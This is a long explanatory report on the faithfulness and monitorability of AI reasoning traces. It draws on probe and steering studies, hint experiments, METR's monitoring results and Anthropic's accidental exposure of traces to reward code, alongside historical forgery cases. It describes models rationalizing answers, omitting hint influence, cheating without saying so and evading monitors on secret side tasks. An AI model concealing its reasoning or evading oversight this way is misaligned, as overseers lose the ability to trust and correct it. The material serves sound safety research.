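Training on these traces can also damage a model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score on a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after training on traces written under the ordinary prompt. Peng and colleagues think the model had learned to write confidently towards a known answer, which doesn't help when the answer is unknown. The training data also contained little comparable mathematics, so learning to write backward from the answer may not explain the whole drop.

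However, a model wrote these traces because it was instructed to, and the results of Angdembay and colleagues suggest that spontaneous rationalizations may differ from them.

### Decoding the answer before the trace begins

A model's activations may show that the answer was available early even if the text contains no anachronism. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in the activations at the last token before the trace, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five small models, none specially trained for long reasoning, on four sets of yes-or-no questions. In one set, the model had to spot anachronisms, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima.

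For each model and set, they took 500 questions and averaged the activations at the colon separately for those the model went on to answer yes and those it went on to answer no. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

They scored each new question by how closely its activations aligned with w, then used the AUROC to measure how well those scores separated questions the model later answered yes from those it answered no.

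They also took 50 correct responses for each model and set, and replaced the trace with either three dots or a similar trace that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Questions | AUROC before the trace | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
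| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, the probes predicted the model's answer almost perfectly before it began writing its trace. They predicted what the model would answer, not just what was true. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right, but its answers could be predicted with an AUROC of 0.988, so the probe must have predicted most of its mistakes as well.

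The probes did worst on logical deduction, where traces helped most. Writing a trace raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on these questions, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. One would expect this if the models worked out the logic problems while writing.

Qwen 2.5 3B never changed its answer to a logic problem when dots replaced its trace, although the probe could barely predict its answers beforehand (0.690). The model may have worked out the answer again without the trace. Cox and colleagues treat the survival of an answer without its trace as direct evidence that the model had formed it before writing the trace, but this case suggests that an answer can survive even when the model had not formed it by then.

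Mirtaheri and Belkin studied early commitment to a hint in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They ran hint tests on three open models and excluded traces that mentioned the hint. When a model chose the hinted option, they tested whether other methods could predict if it would have chosen that option without the hint. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, made this prediction from the prompt, the whole trace and the answer. A probe on the tested model's activations from before the trace did about as well, and a probe on its activations at the end of the trace did better.

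The task is harder before the trace exists, because nobody knows yet whether the model will follow the hint. The early probes separated hint-driven cases from all others with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. They might partly be detecting how hard a question is for the model, since an unsure model is easier to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes rely on and whether those features cause the behaviour.

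They also tested how accurately a probe could identify, at different points in a trace, the option the hint had favoured. In one set of traces from Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 99% at the start, fell close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. A reader would see no sign of this, since none of these traces mentioned the hint.

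### Text that continues after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answer through whole traces from two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, they cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately, and they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which answer the text had reached, if any.

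On MMLU-Redux, a test of general academic knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose. A score of 0 means they rose together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

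In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident in the final answer from start to finish. One question was about the historical meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident in option B before the trace began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Much of this kind of text is unnecessary for the answer. Stopping each MMLU-Redux trace as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, and using the probe's answer, kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens.

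Remarks such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" are modest evidence of real deliberation. Boppana and colleagues found 45 changes of direction per 1,000 steps in ordinary traces and 20 per 1,000 in those where the probe was confident throughout, and they conclude that these moments are genuine. But the first rate is little more than twice the second, and the model still wrote many such remarks when the probe showed no doubt. The remarks also had no consistent timing relative to shifts in the probe's confidence, tending to follow a shift in some cases and precede one in others.

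Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, approached the timing from the other end and asked when further steps stop affecting the answer. They corrupted one step, cut off everything after it, and measured the change in the model's margin, which is its score for the correct answer minus its score for the best alternative:

loss of confidence = (margin with clean trace − margin with corrupted trace) / |margin with clean trace| × 100.

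If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the loss is −50, meaning the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

Ye and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both lost about 96 points, so their answers depended heavily on the steps. On logic problems about invented categories, DeepSeek-Coder lost 84.3 points and Llama 20.6, while Gemma-2-9B had a score of −52.5 with 99% accuracy. They conclude that Gemma had computed the answer in advance and that the trace only interfered. Gemma may also have reacted to the corruption itself, as Kang and colleagues found with edited sums.

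Ye and colleagues define the reasoning horizon as the step whose corruption does the most damage. They place it 70–85% of the way through a trace and consider later steps largely dispensable. Their results vary more than that, from step 5 of 8 on school mathematics to the last of 16 steps on the logic problems. For two of the three models, the logic traces therefore had no dispensable steps at the end. The design also makes late steps hard to judge, because a small loss from corrupting one may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough.

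A late horizon is not a sign of backdating. If a model works out the answer in five steps and then restates it in three more, the last three are redundant, but the answer still came from the reasoning. The "New World Order" trace is different because the answer was available before the first step.

### Whether an early answer means a fabricated trace

An answer that a probe can find early may be only a first guess. In another example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe initially favoured an option that would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered the choices. At step 38 the reasoning text identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Anyone checking the activations just before that step would have thought the answer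 was settled.

A person who guesses 15 km and then checks the guess is reasoning honestly, provided that a failed check would change his mind. Cox and colleagues come close to testing this by substituting wrong reasoning traces. Their probes could predict answers about anachronisms and about social behaviour almost equally well in advance, but a wrong trace overturned 52–78% of the answers about anachronisms and only 10–38% of those about social behaviour. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn them. The written reasoning seems to have had more chance of changing the answers about anachronisms, although a model that changes its answer after a bad argument is not necessarily checking that answer carefully.

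A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover the hinted option from the activations even when the model had chosen a different one. Ye and colleagues used a probe on Gemma-2-9B to identify how many brackets were still open in a sequence, with 82.0% accuracy. The model needed this information to choose the next closing bracket, but it got none of those problems right. Similarly, a forced answer shows that a model could answer at a given point, but not that it had stopped considering alternatives.

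Steering helps to determine whether the early information affects the answer. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of their direction w to the activations while the model wrote, which pushed it towards yes or, with the sign reversed, towards no. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Pushing along w changed more answers than the random pushes did in all five models, and the difference was clearest in the larger ones. The random pushes still changed up to about half of the answers, which is the rate that guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions.

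The written reasoning changed as well. In one sports question, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and based its conclusion on that. In a logic problem where Mel had finished above Ada, the model wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel. Other traces included true premises that the model then ignored. In one, it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that same statement implausible.

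Cox and colleagues argue that the steering had not simply broken the models, because inventing suitable premises takes intact reasoning. Their own classifications only partly support this. A judging model classified a random sample of 200 steered traces: 47 had false premises that supported the conclusion, and 40 had true premises that did not support it. Another 108 had false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, which looks more like breakdown than rationalization.

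Steering therefore adds evidence that the direction found before the trace can influence the answer, and that a model may write false premises to fit an answer imposed on it. It does not show that the model's own early answer has this effect without steering. Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token after the prompt, including those where it stated its answer, so they may have changed the answer directly. They suggest stopping the steering before the final answer to test whether it changes the answer directly or through the reasoning.

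Cox and colleagues also tried the method on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Before the trace, the probe could predict the model's answers to the anachronism questions with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering hardly changed those answers. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. If so, the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found in larger reasoning models may not have determined the final ones, but their study did not test this with steering.

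Even if a model settled on its answer early, that is evidence against only some of what it writes. In the "New World Order" trace, the probe's confidence is hard to reconcile with the model's statement that it still needed to recall the term. The model's later comments on the four options could still be true, and they could be its reasons for preferring B if it had weighed the same considerations in its activations before it began to write.

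## Provenance: how the trace was made and how it reached the reader

### The Gospel of Jesus' Wife

In September 2012 Karen King, a historian of Christianity at Harvard, presented a scrap of papyrus about 1½ by 3 inches. Its text, in Coptic, a form of the Egyptian language, includes the words "Jesus said to them, my wife". Harvard Gazette's *Papyrus fragment put to test* (2014) describes the laboratory tests that followed. Radiocarbon dating placed the papyrus between 659 and 859 CE, and the carbon in the ink matched samples from the first to the eighth century. Specialists also looked for ink pooled on the lower fibres, which would have meant that someone wrote on the papyrus after it was damaged. They found none, and King concluded that the fragment almost certainly came from early Christians. But nobody knew who had discovered it or where.

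Many scholars still doubted it, citing mistakes in the Coptic grammar and overlaps with the Gospel of Thomas, including what looked like a typo from a modern edition. In 2014, as Bible History Daily recounts, Christian Askeland showed that another fragment from the same anonymous owner was a forgery. King did not concede until June 2016, when the journalist Ariel Sabar traced the papyrus to Walter Fritz, a Florida businessman who had once studied Coptic. People who knew the supposed previous owner said he had never had such a papyrus, and a letter supporting the story appeared to be forged too. Fritz denied forging the fragment. According to MPR News' *'Jesus's wife' papyrus is likely a fake, professor now says* (2016), King then accepted that a modern forgery was more likely than not. Sabar's *Karen King Responds to 'The Unbelievable Tale of Jesus's Wife'* (2016) quotes her as saying his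 article had helped her see that "provenance can be investigated".

The radiocarbon date was probably right. The usual explanation is that a modern forger wrote on a blank piece of old papyrus in a simple carbon ink, which is as easy to make now as it was in antiquity. Later tests found similarities to modern ink. Dating the papyrus could not show when someone had written on it. Similarly, the fluent language and valid steps in a rationalized trace don't show how the model reached its answer.

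Kruger, in *The Likely Forger Behind the Gospel of Jesus' Wife*, finds it remarkable that King had not looked into who discovered the document, who owned it and how it had changed hands. A reader of a trace can similarly ask what the text was for, how training shaped it, and who or what handled it before it reached them. The developer usually knows much of this, whereas Sabar had to track down witnesses years later.

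### Working records and accounts for readers

The French medievalist Marc Bloch wrote *The Historian's Craft* during the Second World War. In it he distinguished evidence that people left to inform others, such as chronicles and memoirs, from evidence they left unintentionally, such as business letters or the kitchen refuse of prehistoric villages. He preferred the unintentional kind, though he thought it could also contain falsehoods. A merchant may lie to a customer in a letter, but he is not trying to mislead historians. Bloch also read intentional evidence for what it revealed by accident. He considered most early medieval lives of saints nearly useless as evidence about the saints, but invaluable as evidence of how people lived and thought when the biographers were writing.

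A trace can be either kind of evidence. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper writes down the intermediate results because she needs them, and a false one would make her answer wrong. If she already knows the answer and writes out the working for a teacher, she can write whatever will satisfy the teacher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar distinction in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad rather than as a purported narrative of the model's reasoning, and expects the trace to be most informative when the model needs it.

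A researcher can test whether a model needs its trace by asking for the answer without one and seeing whether the model still gets it. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that when a model needs the trace, a monitor can read the model's reasoning there. They observed that earlier demonstrations of unfaithful traces had used tasks the models could do without one, so the trace could be a rationalization of an answer the model had already computed. In their own experiments, where the model needed the trace, the monitor performed almost perfectly.

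In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot repeated the work on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without saying so. With hints that took some computation to decode, they did this only slightly more often than they gave the same answer with no hint. The largest gap was five percentage points, for Qwen3-32B. Dhoot points out that the models may have been unable to decode the harder hints, or less inclined to use them, and the experiment can't separate these explanations from an inability to hide the decoding.

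METR's experiment largely avoids this difficulty, because it used only clues that the model could reliably decode with a trace. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. One of the 131 clues was a note in a software log giving the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. The model had to count the 54 characters and add them to get 4,056. METR counted a clue as requiring a trace if the model gave the right number a probability of 1% or less when asked to decode the clue without writing anything first.

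The researchers examined 21,272 runs with clues of this kind. Only three had traces that plausibly hid both the use of the clue and the steps of decoding it, and those three may have been labelling errors.

This result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's examples, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. The trace passes because it contains the calculation, even though the dream is invented. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. The traces were therefore very good evidence of what the models had calculated, but much poorer evidence of where the numbers had come from.

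The traces also revealed more than they stated. METR had OpenAI's o3 model read each problem and trace, without the original prompt, and judge whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that did not. It caught about 99% even where the clue was simple enough for the model to understand without a trace. The problems were too hard for the models, so a trace that ended in the right answer presumably contained no real solution, and o3 could notice that it was missing. Bloch read the lives of saints in much the same way. However, the models usually ignored the clues until METR wrote an unnatural prompt to make the models use them, and METR was concerned that this prompt might also have made the models mention the clues more often.

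How much a reader can infer also depends on how tightly the answer constrains the reasoning. In Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, monitors that read a small model's traces were about as good as a probe at detecting its reliance on hints in school mathematics, where a copied answer often failed to match the written steps. They did less well on common-sense questions. Many different arguments can support the same common-sense answer, so it is easier for a rationalization to fit.

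### Needed traces that leave something out

A model may need a trace for the task without needing it for the influence the reader cares about. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical diagnosis, among other tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose among ten thyroid conditions using up to 22 facts about a patient. The researchers ran each case many times with a particular fact in the prompt and many times without that fact. They counted the trace as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. In these cases the model cannot have had the diagnosis ready before it began to write.

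They estimated how often a fact mattered with a formula borrowed from epidemiology:

R = (rate of correct answers with the fact − rate without it) / rate with the fact.

If the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, R is 0.2, which means the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The true share may be larger, because the patient's sex could also have influenced answers that would have been correct without it. Bürger and colleagues then had another model check how often the traces used this fact in their reasoning, not counting traces that only repeated it from the prompt. If traces use the fact less often than R, some of them must be omitting its influence.

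The patient's sex affected at least 19% of the correct answers with a necessary trace, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) affected at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either as a factor.

The model may have done the necessary reasoning in the trace and taken the patient's sex into account only at the end, in a single step that needed no writing. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the fact in question (the patient's sex or the thyroxine field) and found the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis. They then added the fact to the prompt, kept the reasoning up to that point fixed, and made the model answer. On average, this produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have come through changes in what the model wrote as it reasoned.

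This is compatible with METR's finding. Counting the characters in a line of Latin takes several steps, and the model has to write them somewhere. Using a patient's sex takes no calculation, so it can slightly affect many steps without any of them being about it. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become dependable when the influence itself needs a long enough sequence of steps, but they add that a model could in principle write unrelated text during those steps. Similarly, a merchant's ledger is good evidence of what he charged because he needed the figures, but it may not reveal that he gave lower prices to people he liked.

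A trace that the model needs to complete its task is therefore better evidence about a complicated plan than about a bias. METR expects many of the behaviours that most worry safety researchers, such as planning covert sabotage, to be complicated enough to need a trace. A reader can't rely on the same argument to find out whether a patient's sex swayed a diagnosis.

Bürger and colleagues tested no model larger than 31 billion parameters, and they admit that it is unclear which influences are important enough that a trace should mention them. A model could get a perfect score by calling every fact influential. Their method describes sets of traces, so it can't identify which correct diagnoses depended on the patient's sex.

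### Why grading a trace weakens it

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the software receives only the result, the trace can take whatever form helps produce that result. If it also receives the trace, the trace's wording may affect the score.

Suppose a model cheats on a programming task and writes in its trace that it is going to cheat. Software that reads the trace may give the model a lower score. The model can then score better in future by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. The trace looks equally innocent either way, so a later reader cannot tell which the model learned to do. Researchers have also penalised traces on purpose to study the effects, and this report returns to those experiments when it discusses how far a test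 can be relied on.

The loss of evidence can be large even when the text shows no sign of it. Suppose a model mentions its cheating in 80 of every 100 dishonest runs and never mentions cheating in honest ones. A trace that doesn't mention cheating is then five times as common in honest runs as in dishonest ones (100 against 20). If training on the text reduces the mentions to 20 in 100, such a trace is only 1.25 times as common in honest runs (100 against 80), so it is very weak evidence about whether the model cheated. A trace that does mention cheating is still strong evidence, because the model wrote it despite the training.

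Rewarding tidy steps causes the same problem, because the model will learn to write them even for answers it reached in some other way. In Bloch's terms, the trace becomes less like unintended evidence and more like intended evidence, as a diary does once its writer learns that a censor reads it.

### Anthropic's accidental exposure of traces

Developers can do this by mistake. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was then offering to a small group of customers. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some of them, the code with access to the traces included preference models, which are trained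 to judge how good a response is. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An earlier, separate error had also exposed traces of Claude Opus 4.6 to the training signal, in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of its training. Traces of Claude Opus 4 had been exposed too, apparently because the company had not yet clearly decided whether to avoid this.

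Critics outside the company welcomed the disclosure but said that a repeated failure showed inadequate procedures and made them less confident that Mythos Preview's traces would reveal an intention to misbehave. They also thought Anthropic could easily have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The smaller error would have been much harder to find, since 100 samples would have had less than a 1% chance of including it. The critics suggest looking for an error like that with an automated check that alters only the trace and tests whether the score changes.

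Even if the scoring software had access to a trace, the wording may not have affected the score. One commenter argued that it probably had no effect here, because the software only had to check whether the model had finished the task. A program that checks for the right number in a spreadsheet, for example, will give the same score whatever the trace contains. Others replied that a preference model reading the whole record could easily give a lower score to a stated plan to cheat, even if its instructions mentioned only the task. Anthropic accepts that the error "would have applied some supervision" to the traces, which lends some support to the second view, at least for some episodes.

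Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, though it considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one of its tests, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model's performance did not suffer, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. In another test, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long traces, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The increase could come from the exposure or from Mythos Preview being much more capable than its predecessors, and the test cannot separate the two.

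Anthropic concluded there was little risk that the model had learned to do well on its alignment tests without behaving well elsewhere. It rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also acknowledged that errors of this kind, and others it had found in its own processes, showed a level of rigour that would not be good enough for more capable models. Its safety argument did not depend heavily on the traces. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, and relies on the narrower claim that a model probably can't do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about something it leaves out of its trace.

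That 8% figure measures how often the error occurred, and there is no simple way to work out from it how much less weight the traces deserve as evidence. The error may also have affected traces outside the three kinds of task, since Anthropic notes that supervising traces in training could affect a model's behaviour in quite different settings. Estimating the effect properly would require training the same model again without the error and comparing the traces, which would be very expensive.

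Some of the influence is also inherited. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic reports that this line goes back to models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Filters with access to the traces had also screened some of the transcripts. Copyists similarly pass on an earlier scribe's omissions, even when no one remembers the reason for them.

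One of the critics doubts that the accidents were the main cause of any reticence in Claude's traces. A model may not distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answer, and sometimes reasons in the answer itself. If so, habits it learns because developers score its answers may carry over to its traces, even when the traces are not scored. This is a guess, but it means that a developer's assurance that nobody scored the traces would not rule out every effect of scoring on them.

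### Raw traces, summaries and sealed blocks

Users often read a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. As a cryptographer explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the "thinking" that ChatGPT displays is a summary, and OpenAI normally keeps the model's actual reasoning private. Anthropic says that users of Mythos Preview also see automatic summaries of its reasoning. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 show the whole trace, which is one reason so many of the experiments use them. Results from those experiments may not apply to summaries.

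A summary makes most of the tests harder to use. The summariser may hide a contradiction, change the order of the steps, or drop a passing remark that a professor had suggested the answer. Suppose a model's traces mention a hint 75% of the time, and the summariser keeps 60% of those mentions. Readers of the summaries will see the hint mentioned in only 45% of cases, and will underestimate how often the model discloses it. The summariser can also introduce faults. If a summary states the answer before the steps, the anachronism may come from the summariser rather than the model. Something suspicious in a summary is therefore a reason to ask for the original trace, but only weak evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

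Some providers do send the raw reasoning outside the company, but in a form the recipient cannot read. When a programmer builds an application on a model, the provider's servers may not store the conversation, so the application has to send back the earlier parts with each new request. OpenAI and Anthropic include the model's reasoning as an encrypted block. The cryptographer inferred from how these blocks behave that they use authenticated encryption, in which the server uses a secret key to scramble the text and compute a check value. When the block comes back, the server recomputes the check value and rejects the block if anyone has altered it.

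An intact block shows that the provider's system issued the text and that nobody has changed it since, but something could have been added before the block left the provider. Anthropic calls part of its block a "signature", but the cryptographer found no sign of a digital signature in the strict sense, one that anyone could check with a public key. Only the holder of the secret key can check the block, so an outside investigator would have to trust the provider to report the result and decrypt the contents accurately.

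As with Duranti's sealed e-mail, an intact block settles authenticity and leaves reliability open.

| What the reader has | What it can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Text that someone has pasted, with no log | What the text contains | Who or what wrote it, and when |
| A summary from the provider | Roughly what a second model found in the trace | The wording, the order of the steps, and any omissions |
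| An encrypted block that passes its check | That the provider issued it and nobody has altered it | What it contains, unless the provider decrypts it, and whether that is true |
| The raw trace from the provider's log | The model's exact words, if the log is sound | Whether they describe how the model reached its answer |

### What text alone cannot settle

Without a log or a seal, a reader might still hope to work out from the wording where a text came from. In *Who Wrote This?*, Santiago Schnell uses a standard result in statistics to show why this can fail even for a perfect reader. He is concerned with telling human essays from AI-written ones. Imagine that each source is a lottery over all possible texts, with known probabilities, and that both are equally likely to have produced the text in question. The best strategy is to choose the source that was more likely to write that text.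 The smallest possible error rate is then

error = ½ × Σ min(P₁(x), P₂(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible text x, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each source would write it. The sum measures how much the two sources overlap. If they never write the same text, the error is zero. If they write every text equally often, nobody can do better than tossing a coin.

The formula applies to any two sources, so it also covers a model that sometimes solves a problem and sometimes rationalizes an answer it was given. Suppose it does each half the time, and its traces are of three kinds:

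| Trace | When the model solved the problem | When it rationalized | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean derivation | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Derivation with a slip | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Uses the answer too early | 10% | 30% | 10% |

The last column adds up to 80%, so even the best possible reader, given only this classification, will be wrong 40% of the time, because the classification doesn't contain the information needed to do better. The taxi problem is an extreme case, since a model can write the same three lines whether it solves the problem or rationalizes the suggested answer.

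The real probabilities are unknown, and under this argument text can still be informative. How informative it is depends on the overlap, which varies with the kind of writing. Schnell contrasts two studies of AI-text detectors. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3% as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%. The detectors seem to have responded to predictable wording, which is common in both AI text and second-language writing. In the other study, Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from one standardised examination and reported near-perfect results, with no bias against non-native speakers.

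Faithful and unfaithful traces from the same model probably overlap a good deal. A label doesn't reduce the overlap, since anyone can write "raw model reasoning" above a paragraph, but it may still influence readers, including automated ones. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish a message's claimed source from its authenticated source. In more than ten million trials with 12 models, they found that cues about a proposed answer's source changed how much weight a model gave it, separately from how plausible the model already found the answer. A language model that monitors traces might also give a confident label too much credit, though the study did not test such monitors.

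Schnell proposes collecting better evidence instead of building a more sophisticated detector. A teacher can ask a student to defend an essay or adapt its argument to a new case, and a writer can keep drafts and notes while working. A model's developer could keep the full prompt, the exact model version, the raw trace, any activations researchers may later want to examine, and a note of whether reward code had access to traces during training. Much of this is easy to save at the time but hard or impossible to recover if a dispute begins months later and only the text survives.

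## Corroboration by independent evidence

Even a complete record of how a trace was made does not show whether the trace is true. A second source that agrees with the trace supports it only if the two are independent of each other and each has some credibility of its own.

### Agreement that is too close

Marc Bloch told pupils at a school awards ceremony in Amiens in July 1914 that when three witnesses give identical accounts of an event, a shrewd historian looks for the plagiarist. People who saw the same thing usually notice different details and choose different words, so identical accounts probably have a common source and are not independent. Bloch also warned against splitting the difference between witnesses who disagree, such as by concluding that two times two is four and a half because one neighbour says four and another says five.

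Copying can be hard to spot when a third party has copied from one source into another. In the cosine problem that Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, the user's answer and the answer in the model's trace were both 4. Someone who saw only those two answers might have thought that each confirmed the other, but the model had taken the 4 from the user and worked backwards.

### The Hitler Diaries

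In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had sixty handwritten volumes of Hitler's diaries. Konrad Kujau had forged them. German police, an American expert and a Swiss expert had already compared sample pages with writing they believed to be Hitler's, and all had concluded that the handwriting matched. According to HuffPost, the Swiss expert, Frei-Sulzer, declared that there could be "no doubt".

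DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* recounts that Kujau had written some of the samples that three experts in three countries used for comparison. To that extent, they were comparing his handwriting with itself and could all go wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker corroboration than it seems.

The contaminated samples explain only part of the failure. Henke recalls in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* that the police also received genuine Hitler autographs from Germany's Federal Archives, where he worked, and still reached the wrong conclusion. Another analyst, Kenneth Rendell, later compared the handwriting more systematically and found that the capital letters E, H and K differed strikingly from authentic examples. The earlier opinions were therefore less independent and less credible than they seemed.

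Henke and his colleague Klaus Oldenhage examined the contents of the diaries separately, so that neither would influence the other. They found little that an ordinary newspaper reader of the time would not have known. Kujau had taken much of his material from the Nazi party newspaper and from a postwar collection of Hitler's speeches by Max Domarus. Checking the diaries against Domarus would therefore have turned up many matches, but these would not have supported the diaries' authenticity, because Kujau had copied from the same book. The diaries also repeated many of the mistakes in these publications, which is good evidence of copying because independent writers seldom make the same mistakes. Two other federal agencies tested the paper, binding and ink, and found that these materials did not date from the 1930s or early 1940s.

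Someone checking a doubtful reasoning trace would repeat the handwriting experts' mistake if they compared it with other traces from the same model without knowing whether those were faithful.

### How much a second witness adds

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis explained the logic of corroboration by imagining several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each could have told any of many false stories, so they would be unlikely to tell the same one by chance, and the truth of the story best explains their agreement. But Lewis thought that each witness needed some credibility to begin with. According to Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Lewis observed that the coherence of a novel gives no support at all to the idea that its events happened.

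Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independence was enough, and that agreement would eventually be convincing even among habitual liars. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Olsson (2025) explains a proof that Lewis was right, given standard definitions of the two conditions. Let A be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two witnesses' reports that A is true. The witnesses are independent if

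P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A).

In words, once we know whether A is true, learning what one witness said doesn't help us predict what the other will say. A witness has no credibility if their report doesn't change the probability of A: P(A | E₁) = P(A).

Suppose that one of ten people committed a crime and each is equally likely to be guilty, so the probability that Smith did it is 10%. A weak witness names the culprit 28% of the time and each of the nine innocent people 8% of the time. If one such witness names Smith, the probability of his guilt rises to 28%. If a second does so independently, it is

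(0.10 × 0.28²) / (0.10 × 0.28² + 0.90 × 0.08²) ≈ 58%.

Two witnesses who are each wrong most of the time have together made Smith's guilt more likely than not. The result would be very different if one had copied the other, or if they were no more accurate than chance.

| Witnesses who name Smith | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but independent | 28% | 58% | 83% |
| Weak, and the later ones copy the first half the time | 28% | 32% | 35% |
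| Weak, and the later ones always copy the first | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Independent, but naming people at random | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even occasional copying between two witnesses removes most of the value of their agreement as evidence, because they will often agree on an innocent person as well. Test results must also be independent for someone to combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios.

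The last row of the table is hard to believe if one imagines twenty witnesses who all name Smith. Roche reports Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji's explanation that people tend to picture each witness as equally likely to be a liar or a truth-teller. Such a witness is quite credible, because a liar has nine wrong names to choose from. A single report would raise the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%. Some philosophers dispute the definitions used in the proof, including Michael Huemer, who had published an early version of the proof. The definitions suit the practical question of whether a second source should change a reader's mind about a trace.

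Independence is a matter of degree. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* discusses reports from independent and partially reliable sources. The philosopher Claveau describes their criterion for varied evidence as the extent to which sources do not share potential reasons for being unreliable. His example is the ICARUS experiment, which could check a report from the OPERA experiment that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The two experiments were only partly independent because they used the same neutrino beam, but ICARUS had its own equipment, and the error was in OPERA's equipment.

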